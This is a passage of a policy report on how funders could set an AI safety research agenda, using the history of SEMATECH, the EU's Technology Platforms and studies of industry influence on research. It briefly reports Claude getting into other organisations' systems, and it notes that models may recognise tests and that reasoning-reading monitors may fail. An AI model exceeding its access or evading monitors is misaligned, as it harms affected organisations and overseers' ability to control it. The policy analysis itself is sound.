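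Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, traces the roadmapping method to a workshop held by a federal advisory council on semiconductors. The first official national roadmap, in 1994, was based on a new chip generation arriving about every three years. The 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap set a two-year interval for later generations. Later roadmaps were international.

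Chips did improve faster. Flamm calculates that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 40% a year between 1991 and 1995 and by 62% a year between 1995 and 1999. He attributes some of the faster decline to fiercer global competition, and there is no similar industry without a roadmap for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the change was due to planning. A roadmap with the wrong dates can also cost other companies money. Moore says that when the industry planned a move to larger wafers, some suppliers invested in the new equipment before chip makers were ready to buy it.

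A safety agenda could usefully copy the search for showstoppers by having developers identify what would stop each safety method from working on more capable models. For example, a monitor that depends on reading a model's written reasoning might fail if later models stop writing their reasoning in a form people can follow. The dated targets are harder to copy, because safety has no agreed measure as simple as nanometres, and they might also be undesirable. Chip makers repeatedly called for a slower cycle to protect their profits, but according to Flamm it was hard for any firm to slow down while its rivals might not. A safety roadmap that took developers' planned release dates as given would tie public research to a pace that the research might show to be unsafe. It would be better to attach each obstacle to a level of capability, so that the list shows what researchers must solve before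 models reach that level, whenever that happens.

### What the evaluations found

GAO, the American government's auditor, was fairly positive about SEMATECH. Between June 1991 and August 1992, it interviewed executives at 26 equipment and materials suppliers, 19 engineers who had returned from SEMATECH to their companies, and executives of ten chip makers that had not joined. Of the 26 suppliers, 23 said their relations with SEMATECH's members had improved. The consortium appeared on schedule to show by the end of 1992 that it could make state-of-the-art chips with American equipment alone. But it would not meet its original goal of regaining world leadership in manufacturing, because American equipment would only match Japan's and Japanese costs would stay lower.

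The auditors concluded that industry should lead any future consortium of this kind and pay at least half the cost. Their evidence came largely from people who had benefited from SEMATECH, and they did not estimate what would have happened without it. They added that it was uncertain whether others could repeat the result.

In *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) compared the consortium with other large programmes in Japan, Europe and the United States. They found that its original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology was hard to achieve, but that its more modest work on generic technology and equipment produced significant tangible results. This supports the change of direction, though it also means that SEMATECH succeeded at something easier than what Congress first funded.

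Statistical evidence on SEMATECH is scarce. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, a paper in the National Research Council's 2003 volume, University of Texas economists Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang counted only three studies with "any claim to rigor". In one, Link, Teece and Finan calculated the members' private rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993, but did not estimate the return to society. In another, Horrigan looked at how share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Members that made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, gained strongly, while specialist chip makers such as Intel gained little. Some firms outside the consortium also seemed to gain, which suggests that knowledge was spreading beyond the members.

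The remaining study, by Irwin and Klenow, is the one that matters most for additionality, because it asked whether membership changed what companies spent on their own research. It compared research spending as a share of sales at members and other firms from 1971 to 1993. In simplified form, the equation is:

*share this year* = *company effect* + *year effect* + *r* × *share last year* + *s* × *membership*

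Here *membership* is 1 for a SEMATECH member and 0 for any other firm, so *s* is the immediate change in spending associated with joining. Spending also depends on the previous year's spending, so the effect builds up to *s* / (1 − *r*). Irwin and Klenow found a small fall in members' spending that was only marginally significant.

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found serious problems with it. Of the 71 firms in the sample, only six were SEMATECH members, and 12 did not make or design chips. When Flamm and Wang reran one published estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, they got a fall of about 0.01. They also ran an estimate using only the firms that made or designed integrated circuits, with more weight on larger firms. This put *s* at −1.20 and *r* at 0.35, for a long-run fall of about 1.9 percentage points. On that estimate, a company with sales of $1 billion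 would eventually spend about $19 million a year less on research.

They then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. The estimate became less stable, with very wide margins of error, although the extra data should have made it more precise. They conclude in their paper that SEMATECH seems to have reduced members' research spending "somewhat", while Flamm, in a talk in the same volume, described the difference between members and non-members as approximately zero. The fairest reading is that members may have cut their research a little, but that nobody has measured any cut well.

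Even a well-measured cut in research spending would be hard to interpret. If ten companies that would each have spent $10 million developing the same test instead develop it together for $10 million, the industry spends $90 million less and no knowledge is lost. Irwin and Klenow argued that such savings don't justify a subsidy, since the companies gain from them anyway. Flamm and Wang replied that cheaper shared research can make further projects worthwhile for each company, and that the change in total spending cannot show whether a subsidy was justified. A safety funder that sees developers spending less after a grant should therefore ask which projects have stopped, since the grant has done well if developers have only stopped duplicating each other's evaluations.

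SEMATECH's members plainly valued it, since they contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. This is much stronger evidence than interviews, but it shows a private benefit and raises the question of whether the members had ever needed the subsidy. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired a National Research Council discussion of the consortium, thought it unlikely that the companies would have come together without the government. If he was right, public money was more useful for starting the consortium than for keeping it going.

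Sources disagree most sharply over what the government gained from SEMATECH. *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller, 2011), a doctoral dissertation based on documents and interviews, argues that the government received no tangible return, partly because it could not get SEMATECH to concentrate on government research priorities such as specialised chips and advanced ways of printing circuits. Benzmiller blames the way Congress set up the consortium. The assessment of SEMATECH may be too harsh, since CSIS notes that it did widen its strategy to include manufacturing specialised chips. Benzmiller is criticising the same industry control that the auditors had praised. The auditors judged SEMATECH by its official purpose of helping the chip industry, while Benzmiller judged it by whether it served the government's own needs. Benzmiller's test is closer to the one that an AI safety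 agenda has to pass, because AI safety research is supposed to protect the public.

### The firms left outside

Smaller chip makers complained that SEMATECH was a club for large companies. Most of the ten non-members GAO interviewed had stayed out because they could not afford the minimum dues of $1 million a year, and they generally reported slight benefits at most. Executives at five of the ten still thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately.

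The president of VLSI Research, a firm that followed the industry, defended the arrangement on the grounds that nobody would have a reason to pay if outsiders got the same benefits as members. GAO suggested an associate membership as a compromise, and four of the executives said that information about the research, or access to papers and seminars, would help them most.

This defence works less well for safety research. A chip maker loses part of its advantage when a small competitor uses the consortium's results for free, but a government paying for safety research wants every developer to use the results, including those that contributed nothing. The agenda and the research funded under it should therefore be public. A developer can reasonably ask that the internal records it shares be kept confidential, but not that it get early or exclusive use of publicly funded research.

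Small developers, universities and independent testers should also be able to submit evidence without paying or joining anything. They will have fewer incidents to report, but they know which problems they cannot study and why.

### When a finding costs the company money

SEMATECH's members wanted its results, and a chip maker that admitted to trouble with a machine could expect help fixing it. Chip makers' main concern was keeping secrets from one another, so their record is little evidence of whether AI developers will report findings that count against their own products.

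The AI record so far is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is essentially the chip makers' reason. It also left an entire incident out of its public risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude, in a critique of the report that the company published, ranked this incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that an abstracted version could have been included. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the incident out, but readers cannot judge that without seeing it.

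On the other hand, Anthropic published its accounts of Claude getting into other organisations' systems, even though doing so was unlikely to help sales. Developers will also tell a trusted outsider things they will not tell the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic went further in October: it gave a six-person METR team nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff, and had no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. However, most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, and a company that invites this much scrutiny may not be typical.

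Developers will probably describe problems they share with their rivals, and they will tell a confidential reader more than they will publish. A funder should expect the largest gaps in their reports where a finding would help a competitor or hurt the company.

### Asking for evidence before opinions

A funder can get much of the benefit of developers' knowledge by asking for evidence in writing and keeping it apart from their views on what to fund. Three kinds of evidence are worth requesting from every developer, in the same format:

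| Request | What the answer should include |
|---|---|
| Incidents | What happened, which model was involved, who noticed and how long it took, and which records the company did and did not search |
| Failed methods | What the company tried, on which models, what went wrong, and whether it gave up because of the science or the cost |
| Access limits | Which questions outsiders cannot study at present, what they would need, and what the company is willing to provide |

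The detail about searches matters because Anthropic overlooked the January incident. A search that finds nothing is much stronger evidence if it covered 481 million transcripts rather than 141,000. Failed methods may be the most valuable of the three, because companies have little reason to publish them and a university could spend a year's grant repeating one. Developers have already written some of this down. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on the limitations of its monitoring and on the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

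Some answers will be too sensitive to publish. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could read the originals, check a sample against internal records and tell the funder whether the public summary is fair. The evaluator should also publish a list of what it had to leave out, as METR did when it said which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The funder could then pool the answers without company names, as in blind benchmarking. If three of four developers report that the same kind of monitor fails, the problem is unlikely to be just one company's preoccupation. Anonymity would be weaker than it was at SEMATECH, because there are only a few frontier developers and a distinctive incident could identify its source.

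The request should cover the evidence itself as well as the company's conclusions, because the evidence may not fully support them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

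Developers should still be able to rank what they would fund, but in a separate document submitted at the same time as their evidence. The funder's independent experts can then divide the imaginary £10 million three times: before reading any of the evidence, after reading it, and after seeing the developers' rankings. Suppose monitoring gets £1 million at the start, £2.5 million after the evidence and £4 million after the rankings. The first increase comes from what developers know and the second from what they recommend. Before accepting the second increase, the funder should ask the developers what evidence they have that the experts have not yet seen.

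## Choosing who writes the agenda, and the record of the European Technology Platforms

Once a funder has evidence from developers and estimates from experts, somebody has to turn them into an agenda. The choice of authors matters because the first draft largely determines what everyone else will argue about. The European Union gave this job to industry on a large scale through the European Technology Platforms. Each platform brought together an industry, its researchers and sometimes its critics to agree on priorities and set them out in a strategic research agenda.

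### How an industry's priorities became European research topics

The first platforms, for aviation and rail, began in 2001. In *The European Commission and European Technology Platforms*, a doctoral thesis based on 62 interviews, Moodie (2010) traces the general model to Philippe Busquin, the EU's research commissioner at the time. By 2010 there were 36 platforms, in fields from steel to nanomedicine.

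The European Commission, which runs the EU's research programmes, had a practical reason to want the platforms. It had once asked for research ideas online and received 11,700, about as many as the comments on the American AI Action Plan and more than its staff could handle. A platform would sort through the ideas first and give the Commission one list that a whole industry supported.

The Commission also wanted companies in charge, because industry's share of European research projects had been falling and it hoped more research would be turned into products. Executives from large companies therefore met first and wrote a vision document with the field's aims for the next 10 to 20 years. A steering committee, drawn partly from the same executives, then set up working groups to draft the research agenda, and the wider membership commented on the final draft. A university or consumer group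 that joined at this stage could argue about the research only after the companies had set its aims.

The agendas fed into the Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), which had €50.5 billion to spend on research between 2007 and 2013. About €32 billion of this was for collaborative projects in ten themes, such as health, energy and transport. Every year, Commission officials wrote a work programme for each theme, listing the topics on which teams could bid for money. They consulted the platforms, their own advisory groups and national governments before sending a draft to a committee of member states. Platforms had three or four months to influence the programme before the first draft, after which only officials and governments could change the text.

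The platforms had little say over the themes themselves. Most were still forming when the Commission chose the themes, which closely resembled those of the previous programme. In 2007 the Commission reported that FP7's themes fully or broadly covered the agendas of 29 out of 31 platforms. This overlap is weak evidence of influence because, as Moodie points out, the Commission had designed the platforms to match the themes.

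The agendas were also very broad. Officials and platform members said in interviews that it was easy to fit in everybody's interests, which helps explain why members were so content with the results. But when a list includes every member's favourite problem, the officials who turn it into topics still have to set the priorities.

### Where the 2009 topics came from

An internal Commission document gives a better idea of the platforms' influence. It lists the sources behind 38 draft biotechnology topics for the 2009 work programme on food, agriculture and biotechnology. Moodie reproduces the list, which breaks down as follows:

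| Sources that officials listed | Draft topics |
|---|---|
| Only one or more platforms | 8 |
| Platforms and other sources | 19 |
| Only other sources | 11 |

Platforms therefore contributed to 27 of the 38 topics, or 71%. The sustainable chemistry platform alone is listed beside 19 of them. However, its members said they had consulted the Commission closely while writing their agenda, to make sure it fitted the themes. Some of the ideas the platform gave officials may therefore have come from officials originally. The list also can't show whether officials would have included a topic without the platform's support, and it covers only part of one theme in one year.

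Three of the 38 topic titles mention social, economic or ethical effects. Officials credited platforms with one of these, on biorefineries (plants that turn crops and waste into fuels and chemicals). The other two, on certifying sustainable biomass and on the ethics and safety of nanotechnology, were among the 11 topics that officials took from other sources, such as other Commission departments, the International Energy Agency and the committee of member states. Three topics are a tiny sample, but they suggest that an industry group can be a good source of ideas and still a poor choice as the only source.

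Influence also varied widely between platforms. A Commission official said the hydrogen platform had worked very closely with the Commission on its part of the energy programme. But the industrial safety platform acknowledged having had very little influence. Moodie attributes this to its broad interests and lack of a specific research focus, and also lists industrial safety among the subjects that were not topical for the Commission.

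### What a survey of members can and cannot show

In 2008 the consultancy IDEA Consult evaluated the 34 existing platforms. CORDIS's *European Technology Platforms evaluated*, a summary on the Commission's research portal, reports that nearly 950 people answered the evaluation's survey and gave an average satisfaction score of 3.5 out of 5. More than 90% said they would renew their membership. Respondents generally found the platforms open enough, and the platforms were reasonably satisfied with their influence on FP7's topics.

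The evaluators recommended that governments keep supporting the platforms but wanted more consumers and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) involved. They warned that platforms could turn into "clubs" whose members used them to obtain funding inappropriately for their own firms. The platforms fell short even on goals that mattered to industry. ERCIM News, a computing research magazine, reports that they had failed to make research results easier to turn into products and had "underachieved" in identifying training needs.

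The survey reached members and other participants, so it provides little evidence about people who stayed away or whom the platforms had turned away. Some of Moodie's interviewees openly acknowledged that platforms had refused groups that seemed to offer little "added value". Of those who took part, 45% came from industry, 40% from universities and other research bodies, 9% from government and only 3% from NGOs.

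With so few critics in the sample, even strong dissatisfaction among them would barely change the average. Suppose NGOs made up 3% of respondents and all gave the lowest score of 1, while everyone else averaged 3.6. The overall average would still be about 3.5.

Members' satisfaction with their influence is ambiguous as well, because they would be satisfied whether the Commission had taken good advice from them or they had captured the programme. Platform members listed influencing FP7 and getting more money from it among their main reasons for joining, so the survey partly measured whether they got what they wanted. To judge whether the public benefited, the evaluators would have needed a comparison, such as the topics an independent panel would have chosen with the same budget.

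### Control or capture?

Moodie concluded that the Commission had used the platforms and kept control of them. It had encouraged companies to set them up in fields it cared about, paid some of their costs and written the work programmes itself. In return it got expert knowledge and the backing of whole industries, which made its proposals hard for national governments to reject. The competing interests within each platform were also supposed to stop any one group from dominating.

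Critics thought industry had captured the research agenda, especially on biofuels. The biofuels platform grew out of an advisory council that included fuel producers, oil companies and car makers, according to a project description on CORDIS. The council had proposed that biofuels supply 25% of Europe's road transport fuel by 2030, and the platform adopted this target as the overall aim of its research agenda. The Commission was proposing only 10% by 2020, and even that target was controversial. Its critics included the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, as the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory noted in *Civil society groups slam industry's megalomanic agrofuel plans* (2008).

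Corporate Europe Observatory's *Industry Pushes For 25% Agrofuel Target* (2008) counts just two NGOs among the platform's roughly 145 members. Executives from two oil companies, first Repsol and then Total, chaired the steering committee. The platform received about 600 responses when it put its draft online, but the campaigners thought very little of substance changed. Kerckow (2008), a presentation from the platform's secretariat, confirms that the steering committee decided on the final document after the platform had consulted the public, national governments and the Commission.

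The funding is weaker evidence of capture. In *Agrofuels and the EU Research Budget* (2009), Corporate Europe Observatory reported that FP7 had approved projects worth at least €61.5 million and that several companies on the platform, including Shell, Bayer and Repsol, had received funding. The sum was about 0.1% of FP7's budget, and large companies in the field would probably have applied for grants even without a platform.

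The target is more troubling because it made the expansion of biofuels the starting point of the agenda, when one of the most important questions was whether Europe should expand them at all. The critics had asked the Commission to fund research into how biofuels affected greenhouse gas emissions. Many campaigners refused to join the platform because they thought joining would be futile, and their absence made it easier for the remaining members to agree.

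Janez Potočnik, Busquin's successor, told the campaigners that the industrial focus was deliberate. Moodie and the critics may therefore both be largely right. The Commission had asked for an industry-led agenda and got one, whereas "capture" suggests that companies pushed it off course. The Commission still chose the fields, but it left much of the choice of problems to industry. In Moodie's account, for example, the platform for low-emission fossil-fuel power stations largely determined FP7's priorities on carbon capture and clean coal.

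This should worry a funder of AI safety research, because the choice of problems is what it most needs to get right. Giving officials the final decision is not enough if they lack the time or knowledge to question what the companies propose. It also matters who the officials are. One interviewee told Moodie that an employee on loan from Rolls-Royce had been a leading member of the Commission team that drafted FP7's security programme.

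### What outside groups asked for, and what changed

In 2009 the European Commission asked an 11-member expert group how the platforms should develop. The group's report, *Strengthening the role of European Technology Platforms* (2010), proposed that platforms work together on problems such as climate change, with civil society groups as full members. Monique Goyens of BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, added a commentary on what such groups would need to make a difference.

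Goyens complained that officials often invited consumer groups at the end, when any serious objection would disrupt finished work and break deadlines. She wanted them there from the start. The groups also had to send the same few people to meetings on subjects from banking to biotechnology, where they faced industry specialists, so she asked for funding to cover their participation. Some organisers had invited civil society groups simply to make a process look legitimate, which made the groups reluctant to attend. If members could have their dissent officially recorded, they could take part without appearing to endorse the result.

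BEUC stood to gain from funding for groups like itself, but the 3% figure supports its case. Goyens also argued that one consumer body and one environmental body were too few to represent civil society, whose members often disagree. Consumer organisations tend to oppose protectionism, for example, while workers' organisations defend local jobs.

Platforms showed little enthusiasm for the expert group's plan, and Moodie reports that most preferred to concentrate on innovation. The next reform came in the European Commission's *Strategy for European Technology Platforms* (2013), which acknowledged that earlier reviews had found the platforms susceptible to capture by "big" players. To be recognised, a platform now had to meet published criteria, including transparency and openness to new members. The Commission would review each platform every two or three years and send officials to take part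 in its work. It also promised to take full account of the relevant parts of recognised platforms' agendas.

However, industry stayed in the lead, and platforms were to involve NGOs and consumer groups only "as appropriate". The strategy set aside no money for these groups' time, and openness to new members is little help to a group that can't spare anyone to attend. It also included no procedure for recording dissent. The Commission stopped paying for platforms' secretariats, which was fairer than funding only some of them, as it had before, but left platforms more dependent on members who could afford to run them.

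### How the EU's AI partnership sets its agenda

The platforms only gave advice, though a few grew into partnerships with their own budgets, such as the Innovative Medicines Initiative. In AI, the EU now works through the European Partnership on AI, Data and Robotics. It began on 23 June 2021, when the association Adra signed a memorandum with the Commission, according to *Artificial intelligence, data and robotics*, a Turkish guide to the EU's research programme.

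Adra represents the partnership's private side, but it is less corporate than this role suggests. *Adra-e*, a page from the German AI research centre DFKI, lists Adra's five founding organisations as BDVA, CLAIRE, ELLIS, EurAI and euRobotics. CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI are mainly networks of researchers, and none of the five is a frontier developer.

The partnership has its own Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda. *Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA 2* (2025), from the EU-funded support project Adra-e, describes how the agenda was developed and sets out a method for updating it. Adra also recommends topics for the Commission's work programmes, but, as with the platforms, the Commission decides what to fund. Adra's *Strategic orientations towards an AI, Data, Robotics roadmap 2025-2027* (2024), a consultation draft, openly takes "the Adra members perspective".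 It names the people in its reference group and coordination team, whereas DARPA did not name the eight companies at its workshop.

The partnership is more closely tied to funding than most platforms were. In one 2026 call for proposals on CORDIS, the topic implements the partnership, and every applicant is expected to plan some joint activities with Adra. This may help projects avoid duplicating each other. But a similar rule in AI safety could be awkward for a team that wanted to test developers' claims, because it would have to plan its work with the developers' own association.

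### What rival developers may agree on

Developers on an agenda committee are also competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the antitrust risk for research consortia such as SEMATECH. Under the Act, courts have to weigh a joint research venture's effects on competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. If a venture notifies the antitrust authorities in time and later loses a case, it owes damages equal to the harm it caused, instead of the usual three times that amount.

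The protection does not cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing unless the research requires them. It also does not cover most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. Rivals can therefore agree to study a problem together much more safely than they can agree to stop working on something else.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 concerns the second kind of agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four chatbot subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they say would make their subscriptions worth less. The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies said the same day that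 they agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a statement, signed in July by senior staff at several labs, that asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. The lawsuit's claims are only allegations, but they are a useful warning to anyone chairing an agenda meeting. Developers that tell a funder which problems deserve public money are advising a government, but if they start telling each other when they will release models or which research they will drop, they come much closer to what the lawsuit describes.

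An innocent division of labour could cause the same trouble. Suppose one developer offers to leave interpretability to a rival if the rival leaves monitoring to it. This would avoid duplication, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to do less research. Companies should also send their spending plans only to the funder, because reading them out in meetings would inform their rivals.

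Amodei had suggested that the government mediate talks between the labs or "at least enable" them. A publicly run agenda committee is one place where developers can discuss research with officials present, but the officials' presence does not make every agreement lawful. The chair should circulate the topics in advance, keep minutes and stop any conversation that turns to prices, release dates or limits on the companies' own research.

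### Rules for the committee

The platforms' record suggests four sets of rules for an AI safety agenda:

| | Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Developers hold at most a quarter of the seats. At least two go to groups that represent the public, and the funder pays outside members for their time. | Industry supplied 45% of the platforms' participants and NGOs 3%. |
| Drafting | People without ties to developers define the scope and write the first draft, with outside groups involved from the beginning. | The biofuels platform inherited its 25% target from an industry-heavy council. |
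| Dissent | The committee votes on topics, and any member can publish an objection alongside the agenda. | Consumer groups found that organisers used their attendance to make decisions look legitimate. |
| Disclosure | The funder publishes every participant's financial ties, including those of staff on loan, and the source of each topic. | A Rolls-Royce employee helped to draft a public programme, and the list of sources behind the 2009 topics was an internal document. |

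The limit of a quarter is a judgement, but it isn't hard to defend. On a committee of 12, it would allow three developers, who would need four allies to win a vote. With the platforms' proportions, the same committee would have five members from industry, five from research and one from government, and NGOs would be entitled to about a third of a seat. A funder can't rely on general rules about balance to prevent this. The European Ombudsman (2024), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, accepted the Commission's explanation for an energy advisory group made up entirely of industry representatives.

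Academics don't automatically balance companies either, because a professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's money or computing power has a reason to keep that developer happy. If the funder can't find enough AI researchers without such ties, it could invite people from other fields with experience of dangerous technology, such as aviation safety. Paying nine outside members £500 a day for 20 days each would cost £90,000, or 0.6% of the Alignment Project's £15 million.

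The drafting rule would still let the drafters use what developers know. The drafters would already have developers' written evidence on incidents and failed methods, and developers could correct technical mistakes in the draft. But developers would have to argue for any change of scope in front of the whole committee, and the funder should publish each change with the reason for it. The biofuels secretariat said it had taken responses into account "where appropriate", so respondents could not check how it had treated their comments.

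Voting may matter more than the number of seats, because it removes the informal veto that consensus gives every member. A drawback is that votes and published objections could make companies more guarded in meetings. But companies would give the funder their most sensitive evidence through a confidential channel, and a company with a good technical reason to oppose a topic should be able to put that reason in writing.

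Disclosure has to be specific enough for readers to know whether a member of the group writing the agenda owns shares in a developer, receives its money or hopes to bid for the grants. When campaigners challenged the make-up of the Commission's expert groups, the Commission replied that industry experts appointed in a personal capacity had to sign a promise to act in the public interest. According to a European Ombudsman decision on the case, it saw little use in publishing these declarations because many were standard forms. The campaigners argued that such a promise can't cancel out a conflict of interest. Nor can it do so for company staff who contribute to an AI safety agenda as individuals.

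Listing the source of each topic would take little work, because officials already have to keep track of it. DARPA could do this for its fifteen challenges the next time it revises them. Universities would then at least know whether they were mostly being asked to solve the companies' problems.

Some platform members joined hoping that inside knowledge would help them win grants. A funder could bar everyone who helps write a topic from applying for money under it, but in a field as small as AI safety this would exclude many of the best applicants. Publishing each draft topic on the day the committee receives it would do less damage and give outsiders as much time as committee members to prepare a bid.

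## How industry influence narrows an agenda without bad faith

Rules on seats, drafting and disclosure guard against companies that push their own interests. But even when no company does this and everyone involved sincerely wants AI to be safe, the ordinary habits of committees, experts, funders and sponsors can narrow an agenda by moving public money towards commercially convenient problems.

### Agreeing on what harms no member

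In a group that works by consensus, each member objects only to the few topics that would hurt it, perhaps because it honestly thinks they are premature or badly framed. The final list contains only the topics that no member blocked.

In an invented example, eight companies draw up a list of research topics, and a single objection removes a topic. Each company has a 20% chance of objecting to a topic that might count against a developer's product, and a 2% chance of objecting to one that helps them all. If they decide independently, the first topic has a 17% chance of surviving (0.8⁸) and the second an 85% chance (0.98⁸). If removal took five objections, the first would survive about 99% of the time.

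Real companies sell similar products, so they will often object to the same topics. When all eight object to a topic, a vote among them won't keep it on the agenda either, so it needs support from members outside the industry.

SEMATECH's members did something similar when they gave up sharing their manufacturing processes and worked on equipment they could all buy. That did little damage, because each company kept improving its own processes. But an AI safety agenda that drops awkward topics loses the research that developers are least likely to do themselves. Consensus doesn't always exclude awkward topics. The Singapore list includes access for independent testers, which could burden developers. However, most of its steering committee were academics, and it had no money to give out, so company staff had less reason to object.

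### Preferring familiar problems

People usually choose a research field because they think it matters. They also know which experiment they would run next, so their own problems look easier to solve than other people's. A panel's ranking of research problems therefore depends partly on who is on it.

Suppose 12 experts rate topics out of ten, and each gives two extra points to their own field. If five of them work on interpretability and one works on multi-agent safety, the extra points raise interpretability's average by 0.83 and multi-agent safety's by 0.17. That gap of two-thirds of a point comes from the makeup of the panel, not the merits of either topic.

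*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. If each specialist had one main area, at least 52 areas were nobody's main area. The areas rated most promising included tests for specific dangerous capabilities and oversight of AI agents. They may well deserve their high ratings, but an average rating cannot separate a topic's merits from the number of its supporters in the sample. A funder running such a survey should compare how people inside and outside each field rate it.

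A search for "leading experts" can also tilt a panel towards industry. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, followed the careers of AI researchers between 2000 and 2020. Those who worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, and those whose work had more impact were more likely to move from universities to companies.

### Following the data and computing power

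Reviewers reasonably ask whether a team can do the work it proposes. A topic looks feasible when data, computing power and access to models are already available for it, and risky when they aren't. Economists call a version of this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there.

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, studied the effect in a laboratory experiment and in genetics. In the experiment, telling people the value of one enticing project led to lower payoffs and fewer breakthroughs, because more of them left the exploring to others. The genetics study relied on the fact that some human genes have close counterparts in mice, which makes those genes cheaper to study. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points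 less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. This is good evidence that available data can hold research back, but the data came from earlier research rather than from a company with a stake in the answer.

Social media research is a closer parallel. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that platforms gave researchers some data on what people shared, very little on what they saw, and for most of the past decade no tools for examining the algorithms. Researchers therefore studied users far more than the design of the platforms. In one recent project, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users but did not let them ask for the specific content those teenagers saw. An honest laboratory might find no harm because it could not examine the most likely source. Meta may have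 had good privacy reasons for the restriction, but the effect on the research would be the same.

AI Forge could create a similar bias, because DARPA promises its teams frontier-scale models and computing power. These resources suit questions about how a model behaves in a laboratory, but a study of what happens to people after a year of using a chatbot needs records of real conversations and incidents. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies hold those records. A funder can reduce this bias by deciding how important a topic is before considering what resources are on offer to study it.

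### When a sponsor backs the methods it likes

Sponsors can also change a field by helping some researchers advance faster than others. The best-known example involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. According to the James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical trials, irregular heartbeats are common after a heart attack and often precede death, so in the 1970s it seemed obvious that suppressing them would save lives.

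In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe a disagreement among cardiologists over how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard measured deaths, which could take years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

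Morganroth's views did not change after he took the companies' money, but the money let researchers like him publish a great deal, write textbooks and join official advisory panels. During the 1980s, even cardiologists without industry funding came to use the quick measure. Then a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs increased them. One estimate is that the drugs killed at least tens of thousands of people. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies had corrupted them.

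Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation to see whether selection could do this by itself. Twenty researchers compare an inferior drug, which really succeeds 45% of the time, with leaving patients untreated, which succeeds 50% of the time. Money never affects what a researcher believes. The simulation repeats these steps:

1. Each researcher runs trials of whichever option they currently think is better. At the start, they can each manage between 50 and 100 trials a round.
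2. Each counts successes by their own method. One method might make the drug appear to succeed 42% of the time, and another 52%.
3. Researchers update their beliefs rationally, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
4. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. In different runs, this pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round.
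5. In each round there is a 2% chance that somebody leaves. A newcomer then adopts the method of one of the remaining researchers, and is more likely to copy those who run more trials.

Most of the selection happens in the last step, when a newcomer adopts a remaining researcher's method. Suppose 19 researchers remain and each runs 75 trials, but a company grant pays for one of them to run 100 more. That researcher now runs 175 of the 1,525 trials, so the newcomer has about an 11% chance of adopting their method, compared with about 5% without the grant.

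In the simulations, company funding made researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants had a larger effect. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could not choose whom to fund based on their method.

Public money could make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials. A researcher who could manage 60 alone would reach 80 with the company's help and then qualify for a public grant too. An equally able researcher whose method didn't suit the company would stay at 60 and get no grant. Researchers found the truth less often under this policy, and much more often when the public funder didn't count company-funded trials toward the threshold.

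One objection to this simulation is that the company knows in advance which methods favour its drug. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, tested a version in which the sponsor had to learn this by trial and error. In simulations of 100 scientists over 400 rounds, they found that the sponsor could still pull scientists away from the right answer, but that adding a funder that chose scientists at random made this harder. They suggest exploring lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check, but they did not model that check or the drawbacks of lotteries. Both simulations show that selection can mislead honest researchers, but they can't show how often it does.

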